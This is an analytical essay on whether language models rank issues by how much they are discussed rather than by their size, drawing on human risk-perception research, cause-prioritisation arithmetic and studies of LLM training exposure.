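# Whether AI judgments of an issue's importance track how much it is discussed rather than its magnitude

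## Discussion, magnitude and importance: the terms and the human precedent

People increasingly ask large language models which problems deserve attention, money or policy first. Because these models learn mostly from written text, their answers could reflect how much people have written about a problem rather than its size. The two can differ widely. Around 1970, tornadoes killed about 90 people a year in the United States, and diabetes killed about 39,000. For *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) examined 184 days of a local Oregon newspaper from 1975 and found reports of 36 tornado deaths and no diabetes deaths. Someone who knew about death only from that newspaper would have had good reason to think tornadoes were the greater danger. The question is whether language models, whose training text includes many newspapers, make the same mistake when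 they judge what matters.

### The terms

An *importance judgment* is a model's answer to a question about which problem, risk or cause matters more. It may be a rating, a ranking, a choice between two options or a division of a budget. *Magnitude* is how large a problem is on a stated measure, such as deaths or healthy years of life lost per year. The measure has to be named whenever the term is used, because a ranking by deaths can differ a good deal from a ranking by economic damage.

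*Discussion volume* is how much people say or write about an issue, whether in news, research, social media or reference works. These sources can give the same issue different amounts of coverage. Beauregard, Danforth and Dodds (2024), in *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death*, compared American deaths in 2021 with a database of deaths in films. They found that suicide was heavily over-represented on screen and that diabetes, which killed 103,294 Americans that year, did not appear in the film data. *Exposure*, a narrower term, is how often an issue appears in one model's training text. Developers filter that text, remove duplicates, favour some sources and languages, and stop collecting at some date, so exposure may not match what the public was reading.

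Models are trained in two stages, and how often a model reads about a topic depends mainly on the first. In *pretraining*, the model predicts each next piece of a word in a very large body of text from what precedes it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers after its errors. An association that recurs in thousands of documents leads to many more adjustments than one that occurs in a single table. In *post-training*, the developer shapes how the model answers, typically with example responses and with ratings of its output by people or other models. This stage can change which items a model puts at the top of a list without changing how often it has read about them.

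### Two meanings of "important"

"Important" is itself ambiguous. It can simply mean large. It can also mean that the problem is a good place to put the next unit of effort, which is how members of the effective altruism movement, who try to direct money and careers to where they do most good, usually compare causes. They split that second idea into three factors. *Scale* is how big the problem is, *tractability* is how far added effort would reduce it, and *neglectedness* is how little effort it now gets. In the version that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours made familiar, the factors multiply:

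> good done / extra resources = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra resources)

The terms on the right are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The percentages cancel, leaving the good that one more unit of resources would do.

An invented example shows how much the two meanings can differ. Suppose problem A causes 10 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs, each a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness) annually and already receives 10 billion dollars a year. Problem B causes 1 million DALYs annually and receives 20 million dollars. In both cases, a 1% rise in spending would solve 0.05% of the problem. Solving 1% of A would avert 100,000 DALYs, and an extra million dollars would raise its funding by 0.01%, so the million would avert 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 50 DALYs. Solving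 1% of B would avert 10,000 DALYs, and the same million would raise its funding by 5%, so it would avert 10,000 × 0.05 × 5 = 2,500 DALYs. The extra million therefore does fifty times as much good when spent on B, even though A is ten times as large.

Attention often brings funding, so additional money may do relatively little good on a much-discussed problem. A model that ranks such a problem low could be reasoning well about neglectedness while appearing to misjudge scale. When asked only which problem is "most important", a model could rank problems by their scale or by how much good additional money would do, and the person who asked cannot tell which from the ranking alone.

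### How people judge what kills

Psychologists studied the same gap in people decades before language models existed. Lichtenstein and colleagues made 106 pairs from a list of 41 causes of death. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, which cause in each pair was likelier to kill a randomly chosen American in the following year, and by what factor. The students picked the right cause 71% of the time on average and the League members 77%. Both groups generally did well once the true ratio passed two to one. Stroke killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only one student in five chose it. Suicide killed more people than homicide, but about two thirds of each group thought the reverse; an Oregon newspaper had reported homicide deaths more than nine times as often as suicides.

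In a further experiment, two groups of students estimated the yearly death toll for each cause. One group was first told the true figure for motor vehicle accidents, and the other the true figure for electrocution. Their average estimates rose with the real figures, with correlations of .89 and .91 on logarithmic scales, but people overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Diabetes killed about 430 times as many people as tornadoes, for example, but the group given the motor accident figure estimated only about three times as many. Estimates for some causes were also well above or below the general trend, and the two groups deviated from it in the same direction for the same causes (the correlation between their deviations was .91).

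The newspaper counts help explain the second sort of error. The number of deaths the paper reported from each cause correlated at only .33 with the real toll, but at .59 and .56 with the two groups' deviations from the curve, better than any of the seven other predictors the researchers tried. Coverage correlated with the estimates themselves at .56 and .54, far below the correlations between the estimates and the real tolls. So people's estimates mostly followed the real tolls, and coverage partly explained where they departed from them. A study that reported only the correlation between judgments and coverage would have missed how closely the estimates followed the real tolls.

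Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed much of the pattern to the *availability heuristic*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's term for judging how frequent something is by how easily instances of it come to mind. Warning people about the bias made little difference. The researchers showed new students earlier answers that were badly wrong and asked them to improve on them. Students who first read an explanation of the likely bias got closer to the truth 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who read no explanation. People were much better at judging the relative frequency of English words, where everyday exposure is close to a fair sample.

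Combs and Slovic (1979) extended the newspaper count to a second daily on the opposite coast and compared the coverage with people's judgments. *Charting Death*, a student project on the same question, quotes their finding that the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases together. By the death rates in the 1978 list, disease killed about 92 times as many people as homicide. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs. what we usually die from* (2025) reports that the imbalance persists in current American news. The papers and the public in the 1979 study shared biases, but this does not show which influenced the other. Both may have been reacting to the same thing, since murder alarms editors and readers alike.

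Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, objected that researchers had usually invoked availability after the fact and had not tested predictions from it. Hertwig's team compared four explanations. People might count the cases they can recall among family, friends and acquaintances. They might go by how fluently the name of a risk comes to mind. The team measured this fluency first by how often the German press mentioned the risk, and then by how fast people recognised its name. People might also register real frequencies fairly accurately, with some pull toward the average. Or they might know only the typical toll of a category, such as diseases or natural hazards. German students then chose the more frequent of two risks, from sets covering the 1978 causes of death, types of cancer and infectious diseases.

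Recall from one's own circle and direct registration of frequency predicted the students' choices about equally well. Their predictions typically missed the share of students who chose each option by about 20 percentage points, compared with 27 for fluency and 29 for categories. Press mentions correlated strongly with the students' choices only for cancers, at about .80, and the correlation was negative for infections in the first study. These results don't show that people judge risk from newspapers alone. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that deaths among acquaintances, though a small sample, are not selected for drama, whereas editors select the deaths that make up what the researchers call the media's "virtual circle". Consistent with this, recalled cases tracked the true rates somewhat better than press mentions did in all three sets. The same researchers also showed that random noise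 alone can produce much of the squeezed scale.

Two other findings limit what the errors can prove. Earlier studies that Hakes reviews found that beliefs about mortality risk depended strongly on the years of life a cause takes and its relevance to the respondent's age group. Someone who ranks accidents above stroke may therefore have been influenced by the news, or may be judging a different magnitude from the one in the question. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, asked people the same question about lethality in four formally equivalent formats. The ranking of causes stayed much the same, and fairly close to public health statistics, while the absolute numbers varied enormously, which makes rankings more reliable evidence than estimates, at least in people.

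### From frequency to importance

All these experiments had people estimate how often something kills, which has a correct answer. Research on *agenda-setting* deals more directly with importance. Its central claim is that news coverage influences which issues the public regards as important more than it influences people's opinions about them. McCombs and Shaw (1972) interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign, asked them for the key issues of the day, and compared the answers with the content of the newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that served the town. The media's emphasis on the main campaign issues correlated with the voters' emphasis at above .96. That figure is based on a handful of broad issues at a single moment, and it does not account for how serious the issues were. The correlation would have looked the same if the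 media and the voters had both been responding to real conditions.

Funkhouser (1973) compared news coverage of 14 issues of the 1960s with both public concern and actual events. He counted articles in three American news magazines, took the public's ranking from Gallup polls that asked for the most important problem facing the country, and gathered official statistics on what had been happening. Coverage and public concern had a rank correlation of .78. Coverage matched events much less well, with articles on the Vietnam War, campus unrest and urban riots peaking a year or two before the events themselves did. This is the human study closest in design to a test of language models, because it compares discussion, judged importance and an outside measure of conditions. But it covers only 14 issues in one country in one decade, and for several of them it is hard to say which statistic would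 measure how serious they were.

### Why the human result does not transfer directly

In these studies, people's estimates of how common a danger is largely follow the facts, and media coverage accounts for part of the remaining error. Their judgments of which public issues matter follow coverage closely, even where coverage departs from events. None of the studies varied the coverage to see whether judgments would change, so they don't show whether coverage causes those judgments.

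Language models differ from the people in these studies in ways that could make discussion influence their judgments more or less. A model has no acquaintances to provide the unedited sample that, on Hertwig and colleagues' account, protects people from the influence of the press. Nearly everything it has absorbed about diabetes or tornadoes comes from what somebody chose to write down, which suggests that discussion influences it more. But its training data also includes mortality tables, medical journals and public health reports, which few of the Oregon students would have read. Diabetes was absent from their newspaper but has a large technical literature, so a model may have high exposure to it despite low news coverage. A model may also be able to state the correct death toll when asked and still rank the problems in a different order. The human experiments on frequency could not have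 detected this discrepancy, because the judgments they measured were the estimates themselves.

Post-training complicates the comparison further, since newspaper readers go through nothing like it. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may pick up human reasoning shortcuts from human writing, and it traces a separate family of biases to the way developers train models to respond. Prompts that warned against bias affected the two families very differently. They sharply reduced the models' habit of picking whichever option came first, but lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgment biases such as anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number), a worse result than in 1978, when warnings failed. The study tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are well behind the frontier of late 2026. Its judgment tasks covered anchoring, sunk costs and similar errors,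 and did not ask which of the world's problems matters more.

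## What would count as tracking discussion rather than magnitude

In the 1978 experiments on causes of death, people's estimates rose with the real tolls but were also skewed toward the causes newspapers covered. A language model's ranking could likewise reflect both magnitude and discussion, so it helps to measure each effect separately instead of asking which one the ranking tracks. The effect of magnitude, *a*, is how much a model's importance judgment rises when an issue's magnitude doubles and its exposure stays the same. The effect of exposure, *b*, is how much the judgment rises when exposure doubles and magnitude stays the same.

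A ranking that follows magnitude has a positive *a* and a *b* of zero, while one that follows discussion has a positive *b* and an *a* near zero. If both are positive, the model's ranking follows magnitude but places much-discussed issues higher than magnitude alone would, which is roughly what the people in 1978 did. Each of these claims can be tested and could prove false. For example, suppose two diseases cause the same number of DALYs, but one appears ten times as often in the training text. If a model rates both diseases equally across many such pairs, then discussion has no independent influence on that model's answers to that question.

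These tests need a question about size, such as which of two diseases kills more people each year. A model could take "Which of these matters more?" to mean which one the public cares about more, and discussion volume is a fair measure of that.

### How magnitude reaches a ranking

An issue's magnitude causes some of the discussion about it. A disease that kills more people leaves more patients, more bereaved families and more reasons to fund research, all of which lead to more writing about it. But discussion has other causes too. Newspapers favour violent deaths over illness, and *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) treats gaps between deaths and coverage as possible signs of bias or censorship about particular places, groups or periods. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out that writers under-report likely events and over-report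 unlikely ones, so how often people describe an event is a poor guide to how often it happens.

Discussion in turn largely determines how much a model is exposed to an issue, after developers have filtered and selected the training text. Some of that text reports magnitudes directly, such as mortality tables, and some gives opinions about importance, such as a politician's speech calling something the defining challenge of the age or a charity's list of top causes. Magnitude can therefore influence a model's ranking through the number of mentions or through the reported figures. Written opinions about importance are a separate influence with their own causes. Post-training can then change the ranking again.

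Psychologists have measured whether people's recognition of cities follows media mentions more closely than population. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, counted *Chicago Tribune* articles that named each of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked 67 Chicago residents which cities they had heard of. Population correlated with the number of articles at .70, the number of articles with recognition at .79, and population with recognition at .60. The correlations were similar (.72, .86 and .66, in the same order) for American cities, using articles in the German weekly *Die Zeit* and recognition by students in Salzburg. For large cities with little coverage, such as Essen and Dortmund, coverage predicted recognition better than size did.

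If population affected recognition only through these newspaper articles, and the relationships were linear, the correlation between population and recognition would be the product of the other two correlations, which is .70 × .79 = .55 for the German cities. The actual correlation is slightly higher, perhaps because people hear of big cities in other ways or because the article count from one newspaper is an imperfect measure of what its readers see. For a language model, magnitude should have a much larger effect independently of the number of mentions, because many documents state the magnitude directly.

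### Four routes to the same ranking

A model's ranking can match discussion volume for several reasons. The simplest is a *frequency preference*. Pretraining makes common continuations more probable, so the model may be more likely to name a much-discussed issue whatever the question. A model with a strong frequency preference would tend to name the same famous issue whether asked for the most or the least important problem on a list. *Event knowledge in large language models* suggests a related effect in older models, which may rate unlikely events about as probable as likely ones because unlikely events appear so often in text. Impossible events hardly appear in text and get low scores.

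A model may instead have *distorted magnitudes*, meaning that it ranks issues by its own estimates of their size but overestimates the size of those discussed most in its training data. Its ranking is then wrong even though it matches its stated magnitudes.

A model with *unused magnitudes* gives the right figures when asked for them but ranks the issues in an order that doesn't match those figures. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in models of up to 32 billion parameters, though the models compared entities such as rivers and cities, not issues. Something other than the figures must produce the order, and it may well be frequency, so one model can have both a frequency preference and unused magnitudes.

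The remaining route is *repeated opinion*. Many writers say which problems matter, and a model may reproduce their opinions. Its judgments would then often match discussion volume, since people tend to write most about what they call important. The match should break down where the amount written about a topic differs from how important writers say it is. For example, far more is written about sport than about malaria, but few writers call sport the graver problem.

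A model may also have learned accurate magnitudes from reported figures and ranked the issues by them. Its ranking would still correlate with discussion volume, because magnitude causes some of the discussion. We would therefore expect this correlation even from an unbiased model.

High accuracy is equally weak evidence that judgments track magnitude. Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested Chicago students on pairs of German cities. When a student recognised only one city in a pair, it was the larger one about 80% of the time. Always picking the recognised city would therefore have scored about 80% on those pairs without any knowledge of population. The useful cases are *discordant pairs*, in which the more discussed issue has the smaller magnitude, as with homicide and suicide in the Oregon newspaper of 1975. The table shows what each explanation predicts for questions about size on a named measure.

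| Explanation | Stated magnitudes | Choice in discordant pairs | Effect of reasoning before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency preference | May be right or wrong | The more discussed issue, possibly even when the question asks for the smaller one | Improves the choice if the reasoning brings in correct figures |
| Distorted magnitudes | Too high for much-discussed issues | The more discussed issue, if the error is large enough to reverse the pair | Little, because the figures are wrong |
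| Unused magnitudes | Right | The more discussed issue, against the model's own figures | Large improvement |
| Repeated opinion | May be right or wrong | The issue that writers call more important | Little if the reasoning cites the same opinions, more if it turns to figures |
| Accurate magnitudes, used in the ranking | Right | The larger issue | Little, because the choice is already right |

The columns are most useful together. If a model gives accurate death tolls for suicide and homicide but still answers that homicide kills more people, distorted magnitudes cannot explain the error. If it then switches to suicide after writing out both tolls, the most likely explanation is that it didn't use the magnitudes the first time. Reasoning is the least reliable of the three tests, because a model can choose an answer first and then write figures that support it, as Lehmann and colleagues saw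 in some of the reasoning they read.

### If all the evidence is text

Because a language model learns only from text, tracking an issue's magnitude may seem no different from tracking a more numerical kind of discussion. A death toll in a public health report is itself a piece of discussion. Models also generally learn a figure more reliably when it appears on many pages than when it appears once, so whether a model states a magnitude accurately depends partly on how often the figure appears.

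But documents differ in content as well as number. A historian who works only from written records can conclude that an obscure famine killed more people than a famous battle because a few parish registers record the burials, even though more has been written about the battle. A model could reach the same conclusion from a single good mortality table.

This suggests a criterion that needs no evidence beyond text. Discussion has an influence of its own if the ranking changes when an issue is mentioned more or less often but its reported magnitude stays the same. Magnitude can be tested the same way, by changing the reported figure while the number of mentions stays fixed. Experiments that add documents to a model's training text can apply this criterion directly.

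Goldstein and Gigerenzer did something close to the first half with people, and found that repeating a city's name made participants more likely to judge it the larger of two. Sixteen Munich residents came to the laboratory about once a week for four weeks and judged which of two American cities was larger. The sessions repeated many city names but gave no populations or other information about size. In the fourth week, when participants compared a city they had first seen in the experiment with one they had never seen, they picked the repeated name 74.3% of the time, where no preference would have given 50%. They also became more likely to pick such a city over one they had known before the study (17.2% of the time, up from 9.6%). Their accuracy on questions repeated from the first week fell from 74.8% to 71.3%, a small drop in a small group.

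The criterion has to allow for repetition as evidence, since a figure reported by many independent sources deserves more trust than a figure from one. Suppose a careful reader assumes that a typical hazard kills about 1,000 people a year, then reads that one hazard kills 10 and another kills 100,000. After one report on each, the reader might estimate 100 and 10,000 deaths, and after many independent reports, something close to the reported figures. More mentions should therefore lower the small hazard's ranking and raise the large one's, whereas a preference for frequently mentioned issues would raise both. A good test includes problems that are smaller than a reader would guess, and it counts a thousand copies of one news agency story as a single source.

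### When discussion is a reasonable cue

A model that uses discussion as a cue isn't necessarily making a mistake. Under Goldstein and Gigerenzer's *recognition heuristic*, someone who recognises only one of two objects infers that it has the higher value. They asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. Roughly half of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio, which helped them because people abroad are more likely to hear of large cities.

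The gain depends on how many of the objects a person recognises. Goldstein and Gigerenzer write α for the share of pairs in which the recognised object is the larger, and β for the share a person gets right when both are familiar. For someone who recognises *n* of *N* objects and guesses when both are strange, the expected share of correct answers is:

> 2 × (n/N) × ((N − n)/(N − 1)) × α + ((N − n)/N) × ((N − n − 1)/(N − 1)) × ½ + (n/N) × ((n − 1)/(N − 1)) × β

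The three terms cover pairs in which one object is familiar, neither is, and both are. With 100 cities, an α of .8 and a β of .6, someone who recognises half the cities gets nearly 68% right, and someone who recognises all of them gets 60%. A current language model has been trained on text about practically every major problem, so it is like the second person. When *n* equals *N*, only β remains, and recognition alone cannot help. The model could still use how often each issue appears in that text, but there would have to be some reason to prefer that cue to the figures the text also contains.

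People sometimes rely on recognition even when they have better information. Goldstein and Gigerenzer taught 21 Chicago students that German cities with a top-division football team are usually larger, and that certain well-known cities have no such team. This should have favoured a city the students had never heard of over a familiar one without a team, but they chose the familiar city in 273 of 296 cases. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) report in a later review, *The recognition heuristic*, that a substantial share of people consistently follow the heuristic even when other cues contradict it. The heuristic can also mislead people. Westerners asked to compare the populations of Hong Kong and Chongqing tend to choose Hong Kong as the larger, although Chongqing has about four times as many people, as *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) notes.

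How much an issue is discussed should carry real weight when nothing better is available and very little once there is a reliable figure. Suppose the more discussed of two diseases is also the deadlier in 70% of pairs. If you know only that disease A is discussed more than disease B, you should put the chance that A is deadlier at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. You then find a mortality table that lists B as deadlier, and tables of this kind order 95% of pairs correctly. If the table's errors are unrelated to how much the diseases are discussed, it multiplies the odds for A by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. The new odds are 7 to 57, or a chance of about 11%. Without the information about discussion, the chance would have been 5%.

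The 70% also depends on which issues are compared. If the pairs match violent causes of death with illnesses, the more discussed cause might be the deadlier one in only 30% of them. By the same calculation, heavier coverage would then be evidence that the other cause is deadlier. A model that gives discussion the same weight everywhere would do well on some lists of issues and badly on others.

### When more attention should lower a ranking

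So far, the unbiased value of *b* has been zero, apart from the allowance for uncertainty. That holds for questions about size, but not when "important" means a good place for additional effort, because a much-discussed problem is usually less neglected.

*The Three Axes of Success* (2026), a framework for choosing a career, defines neglectedness as one divided by the resources a problem already receives. On scales from 0 to 5, it rates climate awareness campaigns 5 for scale and 1 for neglectedness, and testing for lead contamination in underserved housing 2 for scale and 4 for neglectedness. Multiplying the two ratings gives 5 for the campaigns and 8 for lead testing. Including ratings for tractability and personal fit raises the products to 20 and 128. The ratings are illustrative and do not establish which cause is better.

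By the same definition, if two problems have equal scale and tractability, the good that an extra dollar does is inversely proportional to the resources each problem already has. If the more discussed problem receives ten times as much money, an extra dollar does a tenth as much good there. A model that reasons correctly should then rank it lower, so the right value of *b* is negative. If the question is only which problem is "most important", a frequency preference could raise the much-discussed problem while a judgment about neglectedness lowers it. The two effects could cancel, leaving *b* near zero, and the tester would wrongly conclude that discussion had no influence. Asking separately about size and about the next dollar avoids this.

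How strongly attention should count against a problem depends on the definition of neglectedness. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) assesses neglectedness with the question "How much research is being done on the problem?" and considers attention at leading conferences. Under that definition, neglectedness partly measures discussion in research papers. If the definition uses spending, attention is less closely related to neglectedness, since a problem can get many headlines and little money.

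For some questions, *b* should not be negative. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that the three factors guide decisions at the margin, such as one researcher's choice of topic. They don't suit a whole research community, because the popular problems would become neglected if everyone left them. So the prediction of a negative *b* applies to one donor's next dollar and much less to how a government should divide its entire budget. The paper also warns against overweighting neglectedness just because it is often the easiest factor to estimate. Even a negative *b* does not prove that a model has reasoned about resources, because the model may be repeating the opinions of writers who recommend neglected causes.

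### Why existing availability tests do not settle it

Several research groups have tested language models for the availability heuristic, but most of their tests vary what is in the prompt rather than how often something appeared in the training data. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these studies, with 30,000 test cases for 30 biases on 20 models that are now well behind the frontier. Its availability test describes a management situation and asks for the probability of some outcome, in steps of 10%. A second version adds a recent example of that outcome. The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so a rise from 40% to 50% scores 0.2. GPT-4o averaged 0.13.

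A shift of that size isn't necessarily an error. Someone who has seen ten similar cases, four of which had the outcome, might reasonably put the probability at 40%. If an eleventh case has the outcome, the proportion becomes 5 out of 11, or about 45%, and the change scores 0.12. The test cannot distinguish bias from ordinary learning unless it specifies the number of earlier cases.

The larger problem is that exposure changes a model's weights during training, while a sentence in the prompt does not. A model could ignore a single anecdote and still overestimate tornado deaths because it had read about so many tornadoes, or it could be easily swayed by an anecdote but rank causes of death correctly without one. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), an early test of GPT-3.5, also examined whether the model relied on the more accessible information in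 its prompt. Huang and colleagues group availability with other biases about how information is presented, but they score the group by whether a model's choice changes with the order of the options. The choice changed in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. These results are useful warnings about question design, but they don't measure the effect of exposure.

Two other works come closer in their definitions. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, describe availability in models as drawing on whatever is prevalent in the training data, "irrespective of the actual significance of that information". That is nearly the hypothesis at issue, but they support it with one exchange in which GPT-3 called a nurse "she" and a plastic surgeon "he", and they did not measure how often either pattern appears in training text. *Capturing Failures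 of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) proposed that Codex, an early code-writing model, would replace the requested solution with a related one that was more common in its training data. In one example, the prompt called for a function that squares the sum of its inputs, and Codex wrote one that sums their squares. This test concerns training frequency, but a programming task has no counterpart to an issue's magnitude, so the test cannot show whether a model would follow frequency or magnitude when they conflict.

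## Measuring how much an issue is discussed

To estimate how exposure affects a model's ranking of issues, a tester needs to know how often each issue appears in the model's training text. The tester can count this for the few models whose developers publish that text. For other models, the tester has to rely on measures of discussion volume, such as news archives or Wikipedia traffic.

### Counting phrases in a training corpus

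A *corpus*, the body of text that a model learns from, can contain trillions of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Searching all of it for every phrase would take too long. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an index that can count how often a phrase of any length appears in a corpus, in a fraction of a second. The index uses a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there.

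The string "aabaca", a toy example from the paper, has six suffixes, one running from each letter to the end. In alphabetical order they are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. Four of them begin with "a", so "a" occurs four times in the string, and one begins with "ab", so "ab" occurs once. Sorting puts matching suffixes next to each other, so a computer can find the first and last matches by repeatedly halving the list, then calculate the count from their positions. With a trillion tokens, finding each end takes about 40 halvings.

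The index stores only the starting positions, at five bytes each, and the tokens, at two bytes each. For an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, it took up about 10 terabytes, and one 128-core machine built it in about two days. A full table of five-token phrases for the same corpus would fill 28 terabytes and could not count longer phrases. Liu and colleagues put indexes of four open corpora online, with 5 trillion tokens in total. A tester can also search for documents that contain a combination of phrases, such as "malaria" together with either "deaths" or "mortality".

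The result is a count of exact strings, so it misses a passage that calls malaria "the fever" and counts a mention in a mortality table the same as one in a traveller's packing list.

### Proxies for closed models

The developers of the strongest current models do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot count how often an issue appears in it. A tester can count phrases in an open corpus and assume that the unpublished text is similar, which is plausible for web text but hard to check. The alternative is to measure how much people discuss the issue.

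News archives are the most common measure. GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, indexes articles from thousands of outlets. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, used it to compare English-language coverage of 22 countries with the number of violent and protest events in each from January 2020 to February 2026. GDELT creates several rows for each news event, so she counted distinct web addresses to avoid overcounting articles. Myanmar received 0.29 articles per event, Ukraine 4.21 and Israel 63.9. The most covered country received 224 times as many articles per event as the least covered.

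Ukraine had the most articles of any country, about 1.1 million, but ranked only in the middle on articles per event because it also had the most events. The total is the better measure for estimating the effect of exposure. The ratio already divides by magnitude, so it is better suited to finding pairs in which coverage and magnitude diverge. The event counts partly come from news reports, and Nemkova notes that they miss more events in countries with less media access. This undercounting makes discussion and magnitude look more closely related than they are.

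Nemkova uses news volume as a proxy for training exposure and tests whether models' forecasts vary with it. She gave Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, both well behind the frontier of late 2026, only a country's name and a 30-day period, and asked whether deaths would rise more than 30% above the recent level. Llama predicted such a rise in all 210 test cases from the least covered countries, while GPT-4o predicted no such rise in any of the 120 cases from the most covered ones. She concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting. But deaths did rise that much in 53 of the 210 cases and in only 5 of the 120, so the models may have learned something true about which countries are volatile. The study also tested forecasts of escalation, not judgments of importance.

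News archives leave out much of what a model learns from, including textbooks, forums and fiction. Fiction has its own skew. Beauregard and colleagues found that films over-represent both accidents and suicide. GDELT, a news archive, also includes too little reporting in local languages. This matters less if the model's training text is also mostly English, but a tester cannot confirm that for a closed model.

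Wikipedia page views measure what people look up. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognise names, uses them instead of Google Trends because the view counts are absolute and archived, while Google publishes only relative indices. It also separates brief interest from lasting interest by dividing an event's total views over a year by the views on its busiest day. An event with a million views has an effective duration of two days if the peak was 500,000 views, but 100 days if the peak was 10,000. Views of English articles miss events that were enormous in one country but little noticed by English-language readers. An event's views can also be split between related articles, such as those on the killing of Tyre Nichols, a Black motorist whom police beat in Memphis, and on the protests that followed.

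Search volume has similar limits and also depends on the news. *What We Read, What We Search* (2018) cites research finding that news coverage of Ebola significantly drove American web searches about it. Agreement between a news count and a search count is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measures. Counts of research publications cover technical literature that news archives miss, but they may not track disease burden any better. A corpus may also hold only the abstracts of paywalled papers.

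Polls record what people say is important, not how much they discuss it. Since 1935, Gallup has asked Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" According to *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024), critics object that the question mixes an issue's importance with whether it is currently a problem. A voter may think national security is extremely important but not name it because it seems in good order. Polls are a poor measure of discussion, but they can help detect whether a model is repeating people's opinions. If a model's ranking follows polls where polls and coverage differ, the model has probably absorbed what people call important, not just what they write about most.

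### Do popularity judgments follow exposure?

The most direct study of exposure, *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026), concerns named entities. It tested two OLMo 3 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed them, publishes their whole training corpus. The researchers indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens with infini-gram, using 16 large machines for seven days.

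They drew 5,000 random entities of each of five types (people, locations, organisations, works of art and products) and their alternative names from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous names, such as "us" for the United States. They then counted how often each entity appeared and kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent of each type, or 2,000 in all. To measure popularity in the direct format, the researchers asked a model to score each entity from 0 to 1,000 and averaged three attempts. In the pairwise format, the model chose the more popular of two entities, and the researchers converted the majority choices into a ranking. This took about 4.8 million prompts. They also added up each entity's Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to December 2024 as an outside measure of popularity.

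The table gives each measure's average rank correlation with exposure across the five types. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Measure compared with exposure | All entities | 200 rarest per type | 200 most frequent per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7B model, direct scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| 7B model, pairwise choices | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
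| 32B model, direct scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 32B model, pairwise choices | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

Pairwise choices followed exposure more closely than direct scores did in every group, and the larger model's answers followed it more closely than the smaller model's. So the way the question is asked changes how strongly a model appears to follow its training text.

The overall correlations are high partly because the researchers kept only the most and least frequent entities. A model that could tell frequent entities from rare ones but ordered the 200 in each group at random would still have a correlation with exposure of about 0.75, because the difference between the groups accounts for three quarters of the variance in 400 ranks. If the 32B model had separated the groups perfectly, its correlations of 0.31 and 0.51 within them would have produced an overall correlation of about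 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.41 = 0.85. Its actual correlation was 0.795, so it must have ranked some rare entities above frequent ones. The correlations within each group are probably too low, because entities with similar counts are hard to put in order. A random sample that included the 4,600 omitted entities of each type would probably give a correlation between the within-group and overall figures.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments align more closely with exposure than with Wikipedia popularity. Their results do not establish this, because the paper reports no correlation between the judgments and page views. Instead, it compares how well each matches exposure. For locations, exposure correlated at 0.857 with the 32B model's pairwise choices and at 0.826 with page views. Mathematically, the correlation between the choices and page views could then be anywhere from 0.42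 to nearly 1, so the choices might match page views better than they match exposure. The researchers could settle this with data they already have.

Even a firm result would not show that exposure distorts judgments of importance, because the prompts asked which entity was more popular, and how often people write about something is reasonable evidence of its popularity. The study measured nothing comparable to an issue's magnitude, and it leaves topics and events to future work. Its page-view figures are still useful for choosing a proxy for exposure. Among the most frequent entities, page views tracked exposure fairly well for locations (0.70) but hardly at all for works of art (0.16). If issues resemble works of art more than locations in this respect, page views will give a noisy estimate of their exposure.

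### From names to issues

Research on causes of death shows that counting mentions of an issue is harder than counting mentions of a name. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares American deaths in 2023 from 15 causes, which accounted for 76% of all deaths, with articles about those causes in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths from these causes but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. The three outlets covered causes of death in similar proportions despite their different politics.

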